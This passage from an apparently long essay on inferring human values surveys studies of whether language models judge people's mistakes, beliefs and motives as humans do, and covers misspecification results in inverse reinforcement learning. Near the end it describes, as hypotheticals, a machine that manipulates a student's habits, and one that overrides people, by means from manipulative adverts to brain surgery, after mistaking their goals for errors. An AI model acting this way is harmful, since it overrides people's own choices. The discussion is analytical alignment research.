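The disagreements most relevant to the proof occur when a person has two conflicting motives and observers have to decide which is the goal and which is the error. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that observers tend to decide by their own moral values. People were more likely to say that a change in someone's behaviour reflected the person's "true self" if they thought the change was for the better. Liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed about the same person's true self when their values differed.

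One of their stories is about a Christian man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Liberal readers were more inclined to see his true self in the attraction. On that reading, he wants a relationship with a man, and his upbringing has given him a false belief that stands in his way. Conservative readers were more inclined to see his true self in the belief, which would mean that he wants to live by his faith and the attraction is a temptation, like the doughnut shop.

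A judgement about someone's true self is not quite a judgement about their reward function, and the man may want both things. Even then, a machine designed to help him cannot stay neutral for long, because it will have to recommend something or at least decide what to leave out. The experiment also suggests, less flatteringly, that people may supply the missing normative assumption by starting from what they think a person *ought* to want and treating departures from it as mistakes. If so, observers agree about the man at the closed shop partly because none of them thinks it is wrong to want milk.

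People also disagree when little is at stake. In the doughnut experiment, they split almost evenly on a question about lunch. According to Evans and colleagues' model, a character who sets out for the café but gives in to a doughnut must value the café only slightly more, or he would have walked on. Suppose the café is worth 10 to him and the doughnut 9. A helper who makes the wrong choice then leaves him 1 worse off. Some cases are hard to judge because the options are nearly equal, and in those cases the regret from a wrong choice is small.

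The Christian man's case is different, since advice that suits one reading could lose him most of what matters to him if the other is right. A few such cases can outweigh many easy ones. Suppose a helper makes 1,000 small decisions a year for someone and gets 99 per cent of them right. If each mistake loses the person 1 unit of value, the total loss is 10. The helper also makes one large decision on which observers divide evenly, and the wrong choice loses 1,000 units. If both sides are equally likely to be right, the expected loss from that decision is 500. The helper would agree with human judgement almost all the time, but nearly all of the expected loss would come from one decision.

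No experiment described here measured both how much observers disagreed and how much harm a wrong answer would do, so we don't know how often wide disagreement and serious harm occur together. The laboratory tasks tend to involve cases where they don't, because the list of goals is short and only a gem or a lunch is at stake. Asking people is the best remedy psychologists have found for misjudging them, but it helps little with the Christian man, because the story already tells readers what he believes and feels, and they still disagree.

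## Whether language models judge mistakes and goals as people do

Researchers use "theory of mind" to describe at least three abilities they test in language models. The first is predicting what people will do, such as whether a man will set out for the shop on a Sunday evening. The second is inferring people's goals, such as concluding from his walk that he wanted milk, as his neighbours would. The third is acting on such an inference, such as by telling him the opening hours before he leaves. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another. Armstrong's prompts to GPT-3 tested only the inference of goals, with a handful of questions.

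### Predicting gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on both prediction and inference. The models were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

To test prediction, Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems from a large dataset of people's choices between two gambling machines. At least 15 people answered each problem. Suppose one machine pays $5 for certain and the other pays $12 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher *expected value*, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability (0.5 × $12 = $6), but many people would still take the $5.

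Across the problems, people's choices correlated only 0.48 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated 0.94 with that rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices. When it answered immediately, its predictions correlated less with both the rule (0.28) and people's choices (0.48). Liu and colleagues also examined GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers and found that it seemed to weigh the probabilities properly in some cases and ignore them entirely in others, which is not the kind of mistake people make.

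They then asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational, and closer to what people had chosen.

The prompt may have contributed to the result. It described each person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", so the models only had to work out the best means. It also described a bonus of 10 per cent of the winnings, or nothing if the person lost. Suppose one machine pays $2 for certain and the other wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The first has the higher expected value ($2 against zero), but its bonus is only 20 cents, while the other's averages 50 cents. A participant playing for the bonus should choose the riskier machine, but the expected-value rule would count that as a mistake. So even in a laboratory, how rational people appear depends on what the researcher thinks they want. The models still fell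 short, because their predictions matched people's choices only moderately, whatever those people wanted.

The result is a problem for the inverted method of inferring goals, which relies on a language model to predict what people do, including their mistakes. When GPT-4o reasoned about gambles, it left out most of the mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be partly because writers and editors remove mistakes from the books and articles used to train models.

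### Inferring preferences from choices

To test inference, Liu and colleagues adapted a 2017 experiment that Alan Jern and two colleagues ran with people. Participants saw 47 choices that someone else had made between groups of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. Taking that sweet over two others suggests a strong liking, because the person gave up two sweets for one, while taking it when nothing else is on offer suggests very little. In another version the items were electric shocks, and taking one shock instead of two is weak evidence of which kind the person minds least.

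Ranking all 47 choices at once proved too much for GPT-4-Turbo, so Liu and colleagues had every model compare them in pairs, 1,081 pairs in all. The correlations below are for answers that the models gave after reasoning step by step:

| Model | Predicted gambles and people's gambles | Predicted gambles and highest expected value | Model's and people's inferences, sweets | Model's and people's inferences, shocks |
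|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o ranked the choices of sweets almost exactly as people had. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with a Bayesian calculation that assumes noisy rationality. So although people often gamble irrationally, they interpret other people's choices as though those people rarely made mistakes. A model that learns from people how to interpret choices may learn this habit too.

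Suppose a man takes the certain $5 because he has misjudged the odds on the other machine. A human observer who assumes he chose sensibly will wrongly conclude that he dislikes risk or has little use for $12. A model that has acquired this assumption along with the observer's skill will make the same mistake, and a researcher who checks the model against human judgement will record a success.

The choices of sweets are weak evidence that this happens, because none of them looks like a mistake. The person could see everything on offer, and no one had reason to suspect a false belief or a temptation. People do allow for false beliefs and temptations when they have reason to suspect them, as in the cartoons about the doughnut shop. The choices of shocks are more informative. People's rankings followed the rational calculation less closely there, and GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's (0.87)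 than to the best version of the calculation (0.74). If GPT-4o had only been working out the rational answer, its ranking should have been closer to the calculation.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human predictions about the same gambles to compare with GPT-4o's. They cite work by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people underestimate how much risk sways others. GPT-4o's predictions may therefore be wrong in the same way as people's, or they may be more extreme than anything a person would predict.

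Liu and colleagues propose training one model to match what people expect of each other and another to match what people do. That seems sensible, but a machine that infers what people want would have some use for both. It needs the neighbours' expectations to judge the man at the closed shop as they do, and a record of his behaviour to know how often he really forgets the opening hours.

High agreement about sweets also doesn't guarantee agreement about longer sequences of actions. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes an earlier system that divides the work in the same way as LIRAS. Like LIRAS, it outperformed language models that had to name the goal directly.

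### Models that choose as people do

A model might predict people better if it made the same choices they do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from 2024 or earlier sixteen questions from psychology and asked each question 100 times.

In the first part of one question, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second part, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having equal chances of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first part and gamble in the second.

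Six of the questions concern preferences, like this one, and ten concern beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions and more rational answers to the belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly answered as people do on five of the six preference questions, but mostly gave the rational answer on all ten belief questions. The older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two of the ten belief questions correctly.

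The human-like answers seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, since GPT-4o also followed expected value closely when it chose between the gambling machines itself. Different questions may explain this. Bini and colleagues' questions include some of the best known in psychology, and a model may have read the usual answers, whereas few people have written about any one of several thousand gambles. The models' answers also became modestly more rational when Bini and colleagues told them to think of themselves as rational investors.

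These results concern what models choose, but a model can recognise a mistake without making it. A psychologist can explain why people expect tails after a run of heads without expecting it herself. Bini and colleagues' findings would matter more if a model predicted other people's behaviour by working out what it would do in their place. It would then tend to overlook their mistaken beliefs, such as the one that leads the man to a closed shop.

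Another approach is to train a model on records of what people chose. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz did this in 2023 with the gambling data that Liu and colleagues later used. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting model did about as well as simpler programs built to capture the same choices. In 2025, Binz and others extended the approach with Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on records of human behaviour in experiments.

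It is uncertain how far such training carries over to new tasks. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tests versions of Centaur on a game in which players sample clues before making a final choice. These models performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models without the extra training, and did not use the human strategy. This is only one task, and Centaur may do much better on tasks like those in its training data. Even if Centaur predicted human choices perfectly, someone would still have to say which of those choices were mistakes.

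### The false-belief test and its critics

The case of the man at the closed shop resembles psychologists' standard test of theory of mind in children. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "the basket" has separated what Sally believes from what is true. The neighbour makes the same distinction in deciding that the man thought the shop was open.

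Early results with language models were contradictory. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that they could solve false-belief tasks, but Tomer Ullman replied that year that trivial changes to the tasks made them fail. For example, if Sally's basket and box are made of glass, she can see where the marble is and should go straight to the box. A model that still answers "the basket" has probably recognised the familiar story without working out what Sally knows. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues used a wider set of tests and found that GPT-4 often did as well as people.

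Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, question whether such tests are suitable for language models. Psychologists designed them to rule out the shortcuts that children might take, but a model trained on thousands of similar stories can take others. Muchovej and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4o has a general theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. A model with such a theory should give consistent answers when the details of a story change.

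GPT-4o was tested in November 2024 on two tasks with the same structure, so every situation in the first has a counterpart in the second. In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. He likes or dislikes apples and oranges and has beliefs about which container holds which fruit. In the second, a visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film in 5 minutes or wait 90 minutes for another, and has beliefs about which is a romance and which is an action film.

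On the first task, GPT-4o's predictions of what Jason would do came closest to those of a rule-based model of human judgement that combines costs, beliefs and desires. But its answers often changed when the task involved films instead of fruit. The correlation between its answers on the two tasks was 0.78 for inferences about beliefs, 0.48 for predictions of actions, and only 0.18 for inferences about desires, which matter most for Armstrong's claim.

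Some of the difference may be reasonable, because waiting another 85 minutes for a film is not quite the same as walking 50 steps for an orange. But that would not easily explain why beliefs carried over so much better than desires.

Muchovej and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's predictions of actions often disagreed with its inferences from actions. Asking the model directly what Jason wanted could therefore give a different answer from inverting its predictions of actions, and the choice of method would affect which goal a machine pursued.

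Newer models handle altered stories better, at least when they reason before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) examines this with an established set of psychological tests and newly altered prompts. Current models that answer without extended thinking still struggle with questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested models on 1,800 such questions in September 2026. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol got 59.4 per cent right, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6. A more structured method raised all three scores to between 70 and 73 per cent, so the wording of the request caused part of the failure.

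### Mary and the mouldy crisps

To judge most mistakes, an observer needs to recognise what someone doesn't know and work out what follows, but doesn't need to reason about nested beliefs. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests these two steps separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three people all judged sound.

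Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. A selection of the results, as percentages:

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The last question comes closest to asking whether someone made a mistake. Mary's planner is working properly but from a false belief, so people say that paying was reasonable. GPT-4o called it unreasonable in about 85 per cent of the stories, far more often than guessing would produce. It seems to have judged Mary by the facts of the story instead of what she knew. A machine that judged the man at the closed shop this way would conclude that he plans badly, and might offer to make his decisions for him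 when he only needed to know the opening hours.

GPT-4o made the same error in a story about a neighbour who sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. It predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When Gu and colleagues told it to think step by step, its reasoning was that the snake made this the safer response, which didn't take into account that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

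"Reasonable" is slightly ambiguous, and some of the models may have taken the question to mean whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. But that would not explain the poor predictions of what people would do, because that question is clear.

The models often had the knowledge they needed. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the person knew, its accuracy rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on predictions and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judgements. GPT-4o improved less, reaching only 42.2 per cent on judgements. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped any of the three models given it.

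Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar effect in smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what people knew in 99.4 per cent of the stories but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9 per cent, which a reminder raised to 63.2 per cent. Showing it a solved example from the same family of stories raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0 per cent, but lowered its accuracy in judging what was reasonable from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. So help with predicting behaviour may make a model worse at judging it.

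These scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Gu and colleagues reported that the same Llama model scored 38.5 per cent on predicting behaviour and 54.6 per cent on judging it. The judgement score is about twice the one Saxena and colleagues reported. Both studies found a gap between knowing and applying, but small differences between models mean little. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its score of 40.0 per cent may understate what the best models can do now. Even so, the problem persisted long after models had mastered the simpler question of who knows what.

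### Using the inference when acting

Answering a question about Mary is easier than helping her. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models act on what their partners know, using 300 tasks in a simulated house. Each model-controlled agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and may send only a few messages. For example, if one agent puts a bowl on a table and another must confirm that it is there, the first has to realise that its partner can't see the table and then send it a message. Juneja and colleagues kept a task only if the agents could complete it when all of them knew everything. A failure should therefore come from mishandling what each agent knows, rather than from being unable to carry out the physical steps.

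On the hard set, which made up half the tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45 per cent of questions about what other agents knew. Juneja and colleagues attributed 93 per cent of a sample of the failures to errors such as withholding information that a partner needed or ignoring what a partner could not do.

The score of zero makes performance look worse than it was, because Juneja and colleagues built the hard set largely from the kinds of task that such models had already failed, and required success in all three attempts. Gemini Pro succeeded in 6.7 per cent of individual attempts. On the standard set it completed 39.2 per cent of its attempts but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions about other agents' knowledge. Gemini Flash also acted better than it reported. So models do not always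 know more about other agents than they can act on. An agent may send its partner the right message out of habit, without being able to say afterwards what the partner knew.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* reports a similar mismatch in the game of sampling clues. Extended reasoning improved eight models' inferences much more than their choice of which clue to look at next. This matters for a helper that should ask before it acts, because it has to choose a question whose answer would show whether the man wanted milk or a chat with the shopkeeper.

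None of these games tests whether a model that understands a person would act in that person's interest, which also depends on the model's motives.

### How much malice a model sees

The models in *SimpleToM* made mistakes about what people know. A model may also get the facts right but attribute different motives than people would. Wu and Shi (2026) studied this in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, using a story about Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services that were never provided. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it within the clinic, to the authorities or to the press. Readers then use a six-point scale to rate twelve statements about his motives, covering duty, concern for others, self-interest and the wish to harm Dr Schmitt.

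Wu and Shi compared ratings from two human samples with ratings from Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, and four Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All the models followed the human pattern in some respects. For example, Gemma, like the human readers, rated Dr Bauer's wish to harm highest when he went to the press. But when he reported the fraud, the four Claude models rated his concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and his wish to harm Dr Schmitt 0.08 to 1.71 points lower.

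The difference also appeared without a list of motives. In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, while at most 1 per cent of Gemma's did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. Gemma could evidently recognise malice but needed a stated reason, whereas some people suspected it without one.

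In the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, people and models saw the same actions and assigned them somewhat different reward functions. Dr Bauer is a character in a story, so no record of his true motives exists to show which judgement is right. The models may be naïve about whistleblowers, or people may be too suspicious of them. Either way, a machine that relied on one of these models for human assumptions would get kinder ones than people hold.

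Wu and Shi also looked inside Gemma for the source of the difference. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a feature such as malice from the model's internal activity. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the activity and see whether the output changes. When Wu and Shi shifted Gemma's activity along a direction associated with a malevolent motive, its ratings of self-interest and of the wish to harm rose to the human level. Its rating of duty fell only after a shift so large that the ratings of other motives exceeded the human level.

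The probes found that Gemma's internal signal for malice was about as weak as its malice ratings, so its training did not seem to have taught it to withhold suspicions of malice. But its ratings for duty and concern for others were well above its internal signals for them. If this is right, asking such a model to be franker would do little to reveal hidden suspicions of malice.

Wu and Shi used only one story and could examine the internals of only one fairly small model, Gemma. The Claude models shared Gemma's pattern of ratings but might have produced it differently.

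### Slips, bad plans and temptation

Dr Bauer acts deliberately, and Mary's only error is not knowing about the mould. Neither case tests whether a model can recognise when someone knows the facts and still makes a mistake. The maze and block experiments by Alanqary and colleagues would test this, but there seems to be no published version for language models.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by describing the maze in text, asking a model after every move how likely each gem is to be the player's goal, and comparing its answers with the existing human ones. The maze would probably be a better test than the misspelled "pear", because language models are trained on many misspellings and could correct "paer" without inferring anyone's plan. The comparison would be most revealing after the player opens the first door and puts the red gem out of reach. Human viewers still named the red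 gem as the goal, but a model that treats people as too rational, as GPT-4o did with gambles, should begin to favour the yellow one.

The studies described here also leave largely untested whether language models can tell accidents from deliberate acts. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws on psychologists' research into when people call a side effect intentional. That question is related, but a foreseen side effect is different from an accident such as a slip of the hand. A direct test could adapt Meltzoff's experiment by describing only how the adult's hands move on the dumbbell, without words such as "tried" or "failed" that give away the answer.

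None of these studies tests weakness of will either. Evans and colleagues' doughnut cartoons would be a natural starting point if researchers also tested them with the two shops swapped. In the swapped version, a model that has only learned what people usually feel guilty about eating would misjudge someone with unusual tastes. People might misjudge them too, so the researchers would need human answers to both versions.

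These studies also don't show whose judgements the models reproduce. Liu and colleagues compared models with participants in one earlier experiment, and Wu and Shi gave their models invented personas that matched a particular human sample. Agreement with one group's average doesn't show whether a model would agree equally well with another group. Miller's story of the lawyer and his injured passenger would make a better test, because readers in Chicago and Mysore tended to explain the same behaviour differently. Researchers could give a model the story without naming a country and see whether it explained the lawyer's behaviour by his character or by his duty to be in court. They could then say that the lawyer lived in Mysore and ask again. The first answer would show which explanation the model uses by default, and a change in the second would show that it had at least learned that people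 differ.

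## How errors about human irrationality change the inferred values

If a machine uses a language model's judgements about people's mistakes, and those judgements are slightly wrong, the values it infers will be wrong too. Sometimes even a small error reverses them.

Over ten evenings, a student watches videos on seven and studies on three. Videos are fun straight away while studying pays off later, and he may give later benefits less weight than they deserve. In a simple model, the natural logarithm of the odds that he watches is V − kS, where V is the value of watching, S is the value of studying and k is the weight he gives to delayed benefits. If k is 1 he has no bias, and if k is 0.5 he counts delayed benefits at half their value.

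Seven evenings to three gives log-odds of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If V is 2, then kS must be about 1.15, and the value of S depends on which k the observer believes:

| Weight on delayed benefits (k) | Inferred value of studying (S) | What he seems to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | Videos |
| 0.6 | 1.92 | Videos |
| 0.55 | 2.10 | Studying |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | Studying |
| 0.3 | 3.84 | Studying |

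The ranking reverses near k = 0.58, so two reasonable judges can reach opposite conclusions from the same ten evenings. Observing more evenings would not settle the disagreement, because every row predicts the same behaviour.

Some behaviour leaves more room for error. If the student had watched on eight evenings, the flip would come near k = 0.31, and if he had watched on nine, no value of k would put studying ahead. If he had spent five evenings on each, any bias at all would put studying ahead. These thresholds also depend on V, which the observer had to assume.

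As with the café and the doughnut, a slight error can reverse the ranking only when the two options are nearly equal. If the true k is 0.55, a helper who wrongly concludes that the student prefers videos leaves him about 0.10 worse off each evening. For the loss to reach 1.84 an evening, the helper would have to believe k was 0.6 when it was 0.3. If this pattern held generally, borrowed judgements would only need to be roughly right.

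### A bias that nobody put on the list

Steinhardt and Evans ran a similar inference on a computer. In their example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. One program modeled her as choosing optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, and a machine acting on that estimate might have cancelled it. When she did the work, the estimate returned to about its starting value, because the program now attributed all her behavior to noise.

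A second program never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. It did better because its designers had let it consider the right bias, that she overvalued immediate comfort. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a person who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. Standard models of limited information don't explain why someone forgets some strings of characters but not others, so a program using them might infer that this person enjoys resetting passwords.

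A language model would almost certainly judge the password case correctly, since people often complain about forgetting passwords. Probably the best argument for borrowed judgements is that they cover many kinds of mistake that no programmer would think to list. But they are usually expressed in words rather than numbers, and "he tends to put things off" describes the student equally well whether k is 0.6 or 0.5.

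### When a nearly correct model is good enough

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a nearly correct model of a person may not lead to a nearly correct reward function. In one of their examples, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and may want high numbers or low ones. Suppose the only recorded choice is 0.9, so the observer infers that the person wants high numbers. Suppose also that people who most want low numbers are a billion times likelier than the observer thinks to pick a number within an interval around 0.9 that is a trillionth wide. They still do so less than once in a thousand choices, so the observer's model of them is almost perfect. Yet the recorded choice almost certainly came from one of them, which means the observer's inference is almost certainly wrong.

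Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the recorded data exactly. That seems right, since a language model may be wrong about people in many ways, but its errors would be unlikely to line up with one student's ten evenings.

Their second theorem gives a reason for hope. On average over the data the person might produce,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

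D measures how far the person's behaviour differs from what the observer's model predicts for someone with the same wants, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases seem to satisfy the condition, although they also give a simple navigation task that violates it.

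The theorem limits the error in the inferred S, but it doesn't guarantee that the observer gets the direction of the student's preference right. If the student's true k is 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, the theorem allows a squared error in S of about 1.5. The actual squared error is about 1.3, and the observer has the preference backwards. Assuming a k of 0.6 instead brings the inferred S much closer to the truth, but the preference is still backwards.

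The guarantee can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues bound D for people who are more impatient than the observer assumes. They represent impatience with a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true factor of 0.8, their upper bound on D is 20. On the same measure, a fair coin differs from one that lands heads 99 times in 100 by about 1.6.

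Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the formula. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the observer a series of models, and its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the models moved from a near-perfect player towards the imitation.

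This is better evidence than most because the researchers knew where the pad was and could check the inference against it. But the observer had only one number to infer, and every intermediate model blended the near-perfect player with the correct model, so each step brought the model closer to the correct one. Language models don't always improve like this, since the solved example that helped Llama predict behaviour made it worse at judging that behaviour.

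Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. Without that assumption, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found would return, and a language model's judgements might remove only part of it.

### Errors with no safe size

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) did not make that assumption and asked which errors about the planner would still let an observer identify the person's best course of action. If the observer assumes perfect rationality, any error in that assumption can lead to the wrong answer. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will still be right about anyone who, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other, even if the observer is wrong about how noisy the person is. If the student has no bias, for instance, changing the assumed noise changes the inferred S but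 never puts it above V.

A student with k = 0.5 does not meet this condition, because he watches videos on most evenings although studying is worth more to him. Assuming noisy rationality therefore works for occasional mistakes but not for regular temptation. An observer would already have to know whether it was seeing a mistake or a temptation, which is the judgement it hoped to get from another source.

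Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to a wrong idea of how actions change the world. They expected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give nearly correct results, but their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), proved that this can't be guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they consider very large.

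The reason is that a reward function can contain large gains and losses that cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. At a factor of 0.90, a gain of 90 today and a loss of 100 tomorrow add up to zero. At 0.91 they leave a net loss of 1, and if both amounts were a million times larger, the net loss would be a million. An observer who assumes 0.90 can't tell from behaviour whether a person has wants like these, because they would make no difference at that factor, yet they might matter more than anything else to a person whose real factor is 0.91.

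Hong and colleagues found that the error in the inferred values stays in proportion to the error about human irrationality, and Skalse and Abate found that it need not. Both results can be correct. When the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, the reward function can't include hidden gains and losses of millions, whereas Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. They also object to measuring the error as a difference between numbers, as Hong and colleagues do. If videos are worth 2, changing the value of studying only from 1.99 to 2.01 reverses the student's ranking. Skalse and Abate's own measure is open to the opposite objection. It ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts that reversal as a complete failure even though the student would lose only 0.01 an evening.

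Skalse and Abate's results are most worrying for an observer who considers every reward function possible. They suggest that ruling some out in advance might remove the bad cases, as long as the true one stays in. A language model could help, since it would presumably assign a very low probability to the idea that the student wants to gain 90 million tonight and lose 100 million tomorrow. Nobody has shown that this kind of common sense excludes every dangerous pair, and it might also exclude what an unusual person really wants.

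*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a more hopeful result. If a noisily rational person with slightly different wants would behave just as the real person does, the inferred reward function works in new environments about as well as the real person's own behaviour would. An unbiased student with S = 1.15 does behave exactly like a biased one with S = 2.31, but it is hard to call the difference between those wants slight. A machine that does only as well as the student has reached the limit that Christiano set for imitation.

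### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Another option is to learn k from the student's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose he also chooses between going to the dentist and staying at home. Staying at home is worth 2 to him, and somebody knows that the visit is worth 3. He stays at home 62 times in 100, so the log-odds of staying are about 0.49 and k is about 0.5. With this k, his evening choices imply that he prefers studying.

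Rohin Shah and three colleagues tested a more general version of this idea in 2019. Shah described the work to the podcast host Daniel Filan. They simulated people with five biases, including overconfidence and two kinds of impatience, moving around small grids to collect rewards. One neural network learned the planner while the program also learned what each simulated person wanted. A machine that pursued the reward functions inferred without further assumptions collected about zero true reward on average, as the impossibility proof suggests it would.

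The program needed two assumptions to do better. The first was that people use the same planner across similar tasks. Shah told Filan that he could not define this formally, because a planner that behaves differently in every task is technically still one planner. In practice, he and his colleagues used a single network and relied on networks' tendency to find simple patterns.

The second assumption had two versions. In one, the people were close to optimal, so the network started as a good planner and then adjusted to fit their behaviour. In the other, the program was given the true rewards for half of the tasks. Both versions did slightly better than assuming noisy rationality, but only when the noisily rational model had to use the same kind of learned planner, which introduced errors that an ordinary noisy-rationality program would avoid. Shah was surprised that known rewards did not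 help much more than a good starting point.

A language model could supply the "known" rewards by judging the easy cases, and the program could then apply the bias it learned from them to hard ones. But any errors in those judgments would carry over too. If the language model gives the dentist a reward of 2 instead of 3, k comes out at about 0.76, S at about 1.53, and the student seems to prefer videos. The first assumption is also doubtful for real people, who may be patient about their teeth and impatient about homework. Filan mentioned that economists get known rewards without asking anyone's opinion by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth twice as much as one. This works for small experimental choices, but researchers can't measure the value of a career or a marriage in lottery tickets.

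### When the machine takes a mistake for a goal

Suppose the student would be better off studying, but the machine infers that he prefers videos. It lines up the next episode and silences his reminders, and he begins to watch on nine evenings in ten. At that rate, the calculation gives studying a value slightly below zero, as if he disliked it. The machine's error has changed his behaviour in a way that appears to confirm the error. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that advertising systems can already do this by showing people manipulative adverts and then inferring from the sales that those people love the product.

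Other kinds of evidence may not correct the error. Shah gave Filan the example of a program that watches someone eat cake and assumes that the person never makes mistakes. It might infer that they don't care about living long. If it then sees them put on a seat belt, it can conclude that they mind dying in a car crash but not from an illness caused by eating cake.

### When the machine takes a goal for a mistake

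Filan said that people can care about their health and still enjoy a slice of cake, and that a machine that treats every slice as a lapse has made the opposite error. That error could be worse, because it gives the machine a reason to take the decision away from people.

Armstrong and Mindermann work this out in an appendix to their proof. They imagine a machine that can either leave a person alone or change how the person behaves, by anything from a manipulative advert to brain surgery. By their definition, the machine *overrides* a reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret by that reward function. Even leaving an irrational person alone can count as overriding them. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

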